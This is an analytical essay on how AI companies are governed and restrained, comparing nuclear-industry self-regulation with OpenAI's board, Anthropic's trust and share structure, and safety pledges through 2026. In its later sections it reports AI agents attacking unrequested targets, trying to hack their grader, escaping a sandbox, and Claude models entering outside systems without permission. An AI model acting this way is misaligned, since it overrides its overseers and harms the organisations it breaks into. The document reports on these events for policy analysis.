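About every two years, INPO sends a team of around twenty people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some are permanent INPO staff and others come from rival companies' plants. They watch operators at work, check maintenance and ask how managers deal with mistakes. The team reports privately to the company's chief executive and gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 4. INPO also passes lessons from faults at one plant to all the others, which nobody had done effectively before 1979.

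All American nuclear operators belong to INPO and fund it through membership fees. Once a year their chief executives meet, and INPO's president shows them how each plant has scored. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face the heads of the other operators.

INPO membership is legally voluntary, but Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, says that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it. The operators' mutual insurance company also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Devanney thinks INPO was founded because of insurance, too. Under federal law, all operators help to pay if an accident does more damage to the public than one plant's policy covers. But in 1979 a company could have owed at most $5 million per reactor, far less than it would have lost if the government had closed its plants.

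The industry's performance improved greatly. In 1980 the typical American reactor delivered about 63% of the electricity it could have produced. James Ellis, a retired admiral who headed INPO, puts the figure at about 91% for every year from 2007 to 2014. The typical reactor also had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980, and none a year by the late 1990s.

Output is a doubtful measure of safety, since a company can raise it by postponing repairs. The drop in emergency shutdowns is better evidence, because each shutdown follows a fault or a mistake. But both improvements also had causes other than INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that reactors ran about 10% better after states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few specialised companies bought many plants.

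### Why the companies listened

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of INPO's success. The title refers to the companies' belief that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

Suppose that 50 companies run reactors and one of them could make a $10 million repair that would reduce its chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000. An accident would cost that company $2 billion and, because of the shutdowns that followed, cost each of the other 49 companies $1 billion. The repair is worth only $2 million to the company itself, so the company will not pay for it, but it is worth $49 million to the others together. Each of the others would gain only $1 million, so none of them would inspect the plant alone, but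 an institute that they all pay for can inspect it.

Rees also describes conditions that few industries share. Many managers and inspectors had served on the navy's nuclear submarines, so they largely agreed on what good practice was. Most electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they lost nothing by sharing what they knew with each other.

They also had a federal regulator behind them. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a scathing assessment of their managers, and the company's chairman and president both left early in 1988. According to Rees, embarrassing executives in front of their peers worked much better once everyone knew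 that the government would shut down a badly run plant.

The American chemical industry shows what can happen without a threat of this kind. An accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and chemical companies then adopted a code called Responsible Care. At first it had no outside inspections, and no company lost its membership for breaking it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that had not joined.

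### Objections to the nuclear model

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the cooling water. INPO had been inspecting the plant for two decades. The owner had wanted to put off inspecting the lid to keep producing electricity, and the NRC had let it wait about six weeks longer than the agency's staff first proposed. Congress's auditors criticised the NRC's handling of the case in a 2004 report.

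The NRC, the regulator that Rees considered so important, was also fallible. The Project on Government Oversight (1999), a watchdog group, found that the NRC had never checked 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made. David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Congress 22 years after Three Mile Island that the country had never had "a consistently effective regulator". If the NRC relies on INPO to find problems while INPO relies on the NRC to punish plants for them, each may assume that the other is dealing with a bad plant.

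Outsiders have little chance of noticing, because INPO keeps its reports and grades secret. The consumer group Public Citizen sued to see reports that INPO had given the NRC, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. INPO says operators speak more openly when they know their mistakes will not appear in newspapers. That is plausible, but people who live near a reactor cannot find out whether its grade is a 1 or a 4. Ellis himself describes self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

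AI companies have fewer of the advantages that helped the nuclear operators. Akhil Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) that they too are hostages of one another and could learn from the nuclear industry. He is right that a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But he also warns that when one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. Local electricity monopolies hardly faced that pressure, which works against the common interest INPO depends on.

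An AI company may also gain customers when a rival has an accident, and it would be reluctant to let that rival's engineers examine its unreleased models. Inspectors would have less basis for judging whether a training project is well run, since AI developers have no equivalent of decades of naval experience. The White House accord of September 2026 is also not backed by a regulator like the NRC. Company heads would have a much stronger reason to inspect one another's companies if they expected the government to halt everyone's training after one company's accident.

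## Company structures meant to bind the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected the pursuit of profit to conflict with safety, so they gave people with no financial stake in the company a large say over who would lead it. This went further than the arrangement among American nuclear operators, who let their rivals inspect them but did not let outsiders choose their leaders. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days.

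### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit organisation that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computers this required, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. A cap this high did not change anyone's incentives until the company had grown enormously.

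The non-profit's board, which controlled the company, was supposed to be the real restraint. Investors could not elect or remove its directors, and only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the company. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed about $13 billion on these terms without a seat on the board.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive without the approval of a court, shareholders or Microsoft.

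### The five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed. In a public statement, they alleged that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

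On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing, finances or safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that letting it collapse could be consistent with its mission. She may well have been right legally, because the directors owed their duty to the non-profit's purpose, but her answer did nothing to win over people whose jobs depended on the company.

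Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The directors asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would consider merging with OpenAI, and he declined. That night they replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

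On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an investigation of his conduct.

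### Why legal control failed

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the other employees stay. The company's value lay mostly in its researchers, and Microsoft was offering to hire all of them. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it did not need one to put pressure on the directors. "We are below them, above them, around them," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that week. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that OpenAI used.

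Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many of them surely admired Altman too, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. But even with the profit cap, staff could lose a lot of money if the board put OpenAI's mission first.

The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Murati. Employees saw none of this. Questioned under oath in 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. A fuller explanation might have kept some of them on the board's side, but it would also have exposed the executives who had come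 forward.

Another chief executive might not have got the job back. Altman had raised the money, knew Nadella well and had recruited many of the people who signed the letter. But his following would have helped him less if Microsoft had not offered everyone a job. The directors could see a problem and had the legal power to act, but nobody with money or computing power had a reason to support them.

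### What the directors and the lawyers said

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes one such case. Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features for the model GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one. In an essay for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

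The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also criticised the directors for acting in haste, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board that month.

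The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors claimed that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and a board in that position cannot judge whether any model is safe. They did not claim that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. WilmerHale's review is more thorough, but OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed incidents like the one with the safety panel.

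### The 2025 restructuring

As OpenAI needed more money, investors wanted the cap on their profits removed. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on the condition that they could ask for it back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years. That December the company proposed to become a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control.

State law was an obstacle to ending the non-profit's control of OpenAI. The company was registered in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states had a duty to ensure that a charity's assets served its purpose. Former employees and other critics urged them to intervene. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control.

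The conversion went ahead that October and abolished the profit caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and Microsoft held about 27%. The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints and can remove all the company's directors.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
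- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its information.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to how it is governed.

These conditions are more specific than the powers the board had in 2023, and state officials can take OpenAI to court over them. A committee that can block a single release is also more likely to get its way than a board whose main power is to dismiss a popular leader.

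Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who wrote a paper on such arrangements with Idan Reiter, is unconvinced. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried points out that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors mostly oversee themselves. Fried also says that Altman selected the current board. That is a little too strong, since D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and the two sides negotiated over the first new directors. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if it makes listing on the stock market difficult. He is less worried about OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

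Musk challenged the change in court. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars before leaving its board in 2018, and by the time he sued in 2024 he owned a competing AI company. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected the suit, in which Musk had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the new structure in place, and enforcing it is now mostly up to the Foundation and the two attorneys general.

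### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders, who had worked at OpenAI, designed a different arrangement. Their reasoning, in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, starts from the harm that a company does to people who never deal with it. Customers and suppliers can negotiate over price and terms, but members of the public who would suffer from an AI disaster cannot. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows directors to consider these people, but it gives no one a reason to insist that they do, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

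Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a body of five trustees who own no stake in the company but can elect and remove some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped to draft the trust, explains that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful before the law had adapted to it. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

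According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's stock market filing expressly denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

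### One share with half the votes

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel" structure with five classes of stock, three of which largely determine the outcome of votes.

| Who holds it | Class | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors |
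| A company owned by the seven founders | F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Public investors, founders and staff | A | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |

Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, together own about 28% of the company in shares that normally carry no vote. Employees have special shares with a vote on a few matters.

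The founders own a much smaller share of Anthropic's equity than of its votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, or about 1.7 billion together. A block of 847 million shares in the company's charitable fund was about 5% of the total, so the founders together had about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

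A majority of the founders who remain in the founders' company can decide how to use the special share. Today that means four people, but if only three founders were left, two would be enough. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share loses its power once the number of founders remaining, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days.

The rules for changing the trust are the most important part of the design. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees could agree changes with the board or with the shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong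 from before the listing, raised the concern that the shareholders' ability to override the trustees might leave the trust with no real power.

The listing has changed who could use such a clause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Public investors cannot do so against the founders' wishes, because the founders have most of the votes. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had to threaten to resign to defeat the board and bring back their leader. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule the trust by voting instead.

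### Seeing, acting and surviving

Overseers can restrain a company's leader only if they find out what is happening, have the power to act on it, and remain in place afterwards. OpenAI is stronger on some of these conditions and Anthropic on others.

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they see? | Directors relied on Altman and a few executives | The safety committee's chair can attend board meetings | Trustees rely mainly on the company and the directors they elect |
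| Can they act? | They could dismiss the chief executive | The committee can halt a release | The trust can replace four directors |
| Do they survive? | Three of the four who acted lost their seats | Nobody has tested it | Nobody has tested it |

OpenAI's current structure looks better than Anthropic's on the first two tests. Its safety committee has a right to information and can stop a specific product, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only change who makes the decision. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic must notify the trustees of actions that could greatly alter the company, but a risky training run might not count as one.

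Expertise also affects which problems overseers can recognise. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. By October 2026, the only one of those five still serving was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Bernanke has more experience of making decisions in a crisis than almost anyone, but he would need someone else to tell him whether a model's test results were alarming.

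Neither structure convincingly passes the third test. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company with guardians who could override its investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, though the company had other troubles at the time. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, against the directors' wishes.

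Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted with safety and tried to remove him, but he ended up still in charge and most of the directors who distrusted him left. Fried therefore likes the clause that lets Anthropic's shareholders abolish the trust. He thinks trustees who know they can lose their power will not push too far, and that investors will have less reason to fight them.

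That advice is sensible for protecting investors, and possibly for preserving the trust, but it is less reassuring about safety. Trustees who back down whenever the opposition is strong enough will be least useful when the most money is at stake, which may also be when a model is most dangerous. Fried made the argument in June 2026, before the founders had their special share. If the founders and staff now control that clause, it protects investors less than he assumed and mainly protects the founders and staff from the trustees who are supposed to watch them.

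### Founder control as protection for safety

The case for the founders' share is that ordinary shareholders might punish caution. Without the founders' share, if Anthropic delayed a model for six months and its share price fell, shareholders with a majority of votes could elect three directors who wanted to move faster and put pressure on the other four. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from this kind of pressure. According to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, the founders say in a letter to investors that they want to be able to move more slowly for safety, even if competitors gain.

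The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares strengthens the argument. At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million once they had given away 80%. Both losses are enormous, but a founder could afford to follow his conscience in either case, since he would still have $18 billion or $3.6 billion left.

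However, votes protect the founders only from shareholders. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The listing and a private share sale brought in about $117 billion, so Anthropic could afford a pause of some months. A much longer pause would leave it with bills that special shares could not cancel. Its suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner found no sign that any has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic, but Microsoft's role in 2023 shows how much a supplier without a vote can matter.

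It is also unclear how much the share adds. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks before the founders had the share, and OpenAI paused training in September 2026 without anything similar. Both were short interruptions that investors could tolerate, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a year-long pause.

The main objection is that the share protects any decision the founders make, cautious or not. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares at Meta protect his decisions in the same way, and nobody presents them as a safety measure. If Anthropic's founders came to believe they had to release a risky model to stay ahead of a worse competitor, shareholders who disagreed could not stop them. This is plausible if Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly. In his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and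 that it will not undertake alone the slowdown that Amodei has urged for the whole industry.

Seven founders are safer than one, because a founder who becomes reckless needs three others to agree. But the seven have worked together for years and hold similar views of AI, so they could easily make the same mistake. The studies of national leaders and Danish firms found that individuals matter most where others can do little to check them, and Anthropic's founders have deliberately weakened one of the checks on themselves.

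The trust is supposed to make up for this. Its four directors are a majority of the board and could dismiss Amodei as chief executive if they judged that he had become dangerous. He and the other founders could then overrule the trustees only by winning over the staff, so safety would depend on whether several thousand employees, most of whom own shares in the company, sided with four outsiders against the people who had hired them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their leader when they faced a similar choice in 2023.

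## Safety promises by AI company leaders, 2023 to 2026

Trustees and directors can restrain the head of an AI company only if they are willing to confront that person. Company heads have also publicly promised to restrain themselves. A promise that requires no sacrifice reveals little about the person who makes it, so the most informative cases are those where caution meant giving up money or a lead over competitors.

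### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to let outsiders as well as their own staff test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

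In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed marking scheme that gave credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, but outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

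At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each agreed that by February 2025 it would publish a safety framework defining when a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks that low.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would accept or named the abilities at which it would pause development, although a stopping point was the most important thing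 they had promised in Seoul. The grades cover only the written frameworks, so a company with a vague one may still have careful engineers.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the power to decide who was right.

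In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to research on controlling superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received anything close to that amount. By then, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

### How the companies rewrote their safety rules

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels based on the containment levels of biology laboratories. More dangerous models needed stronger precautions, and Anthropic promised to pause training if they were not ready in time. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. This sequence is some of the best evidence for Amodei's "Race to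 the Top" theory that rivals copy a responsible company.

Companies also loosened their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A month later, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for its third safety level just before first applying that level to a model. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, pointed out that Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop some of its own employees from stealing the model's weights.

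In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the revised policy, the company would delay development if its leaders believed that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The revision separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review.

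Kaplan's reasoning matches the race model, in which a team that takes precautions alone may lose to a less careful one. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, keeping it had come to require a greater sacrifice. The people who had made the promise also judged whether they were keeping it and could rewrite it, so it restrained them only as long as they agreed with it.

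### The Hugging Face incident and the call for pacing

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 changed how company heads spoke about risk. In his September essay, Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to hack the "grader", the system scoring their performance. They did little economic damage.

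On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Altman told Axios (2026) on 3 September that he would not draw sweeping conclusions from the one incident, but that rapid progress in "unknown waters" called for great care. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) included a statement that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

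In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that he feared a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

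Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause. The models of that time could not pursue goals or deceive people in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from them. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

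His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because they are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen.

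Amodei was not the first company head that season to urge caution or to act on it. OpenAI had stopped training in August, before his essay appeared. In September it also paused training and testing of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees saw the danger early, but the executives who could act on it did so only after an accident.

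### The four steps of the White House accord

Trump and the company heads signed their accord on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
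2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it reveals.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They made the promise about break-ins because three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

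The accord's four steps resemble ordinary corporate auditing. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires it to stop when an auditor finds something alarming. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. Signing therefore required little of them, and the accord is weak evidence that anyone acted from conscience.

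Trump expected AI companies to act safely out of self-interest. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, adding that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). American nuclear operators police each other for a similar reason, but they also answer to a regulator that can close their plants. Trump promised only a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and one person to oversee the voluntary agreement.

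Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but David Sacks, the president's adviser, saw it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text is consistent with both views, because it says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for on 30 November

By the end of November both companies wanted more than the accord, but they asked for different things. Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, a speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The law would also include a wider power to control the pace of frontier AI development.

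If a company finished three frontier models a year and waited 90 days before letting its developers use each one, they would spend 270 days of the year working with an older model than its best. The wait would slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, and it would give evaluators time to find a model's faults before it influenced the next one. Human researchers could still make progress during the wait, as could their older AI tools.

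Altman and Brockman proposed two principles, which OpenAI worded as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and proof of sufficient safeguards before each new threshold. Their reason, which Amodei did not give, was that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not be enough to make unlimited capability acceptable.

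OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no company could go below.

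A single number is easy to compare across companies if they all test their models on the same text. But further training or new tools can make a model much more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would set the first threshold based on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but harder to measure.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
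|---|---|---|
| Main limit | How fast new models help to build newer ones | How far AI's abilities exceed people's |
| First number | A wait of 60 to 90 days | None |
| Who would check | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| Who would enforce it | The government, which could block training or release | Not specified |

Constantin points out these gaps in OpenAI's proposal. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that publicly accepts the principle of a limit may find it harder to oppose a specific limit later. But as the proposal stands, nobody could say at what point OpenAI had broken its promise.

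Amodei's plan is specific enough for opponents to criticize its details. Sacks accused him of regulatory capture and objected that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while businesses that adapt many small models for their own use could not. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. A law that applied only to the most capable models could address part of Sacks's objection.

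Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Amodei regards a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the American lead allowed.

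### What caution cost the companies

Both companies gave something up in 2026.

| When | What the company did |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model |
| Autumn | Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators |
| November | Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed releases of frontier models |
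| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks |
| From 30 November | Anthropic adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post, thought the delay was only part of what Anthropic was giving up, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety.

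Some of this caution also served the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing accidents, after which it would have been hard to carry on as before. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice, since Amodei said that no incident had forced it. Lotz reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

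Anthropic unilaterally delayed training only nine months after it dropped its promise to do so, acting more cautiously than its policy required. An outsider who relied on the company's written promises would therefore have overestimated how firm its commitment was in 2025 and underestimated its restraint in late 2026.

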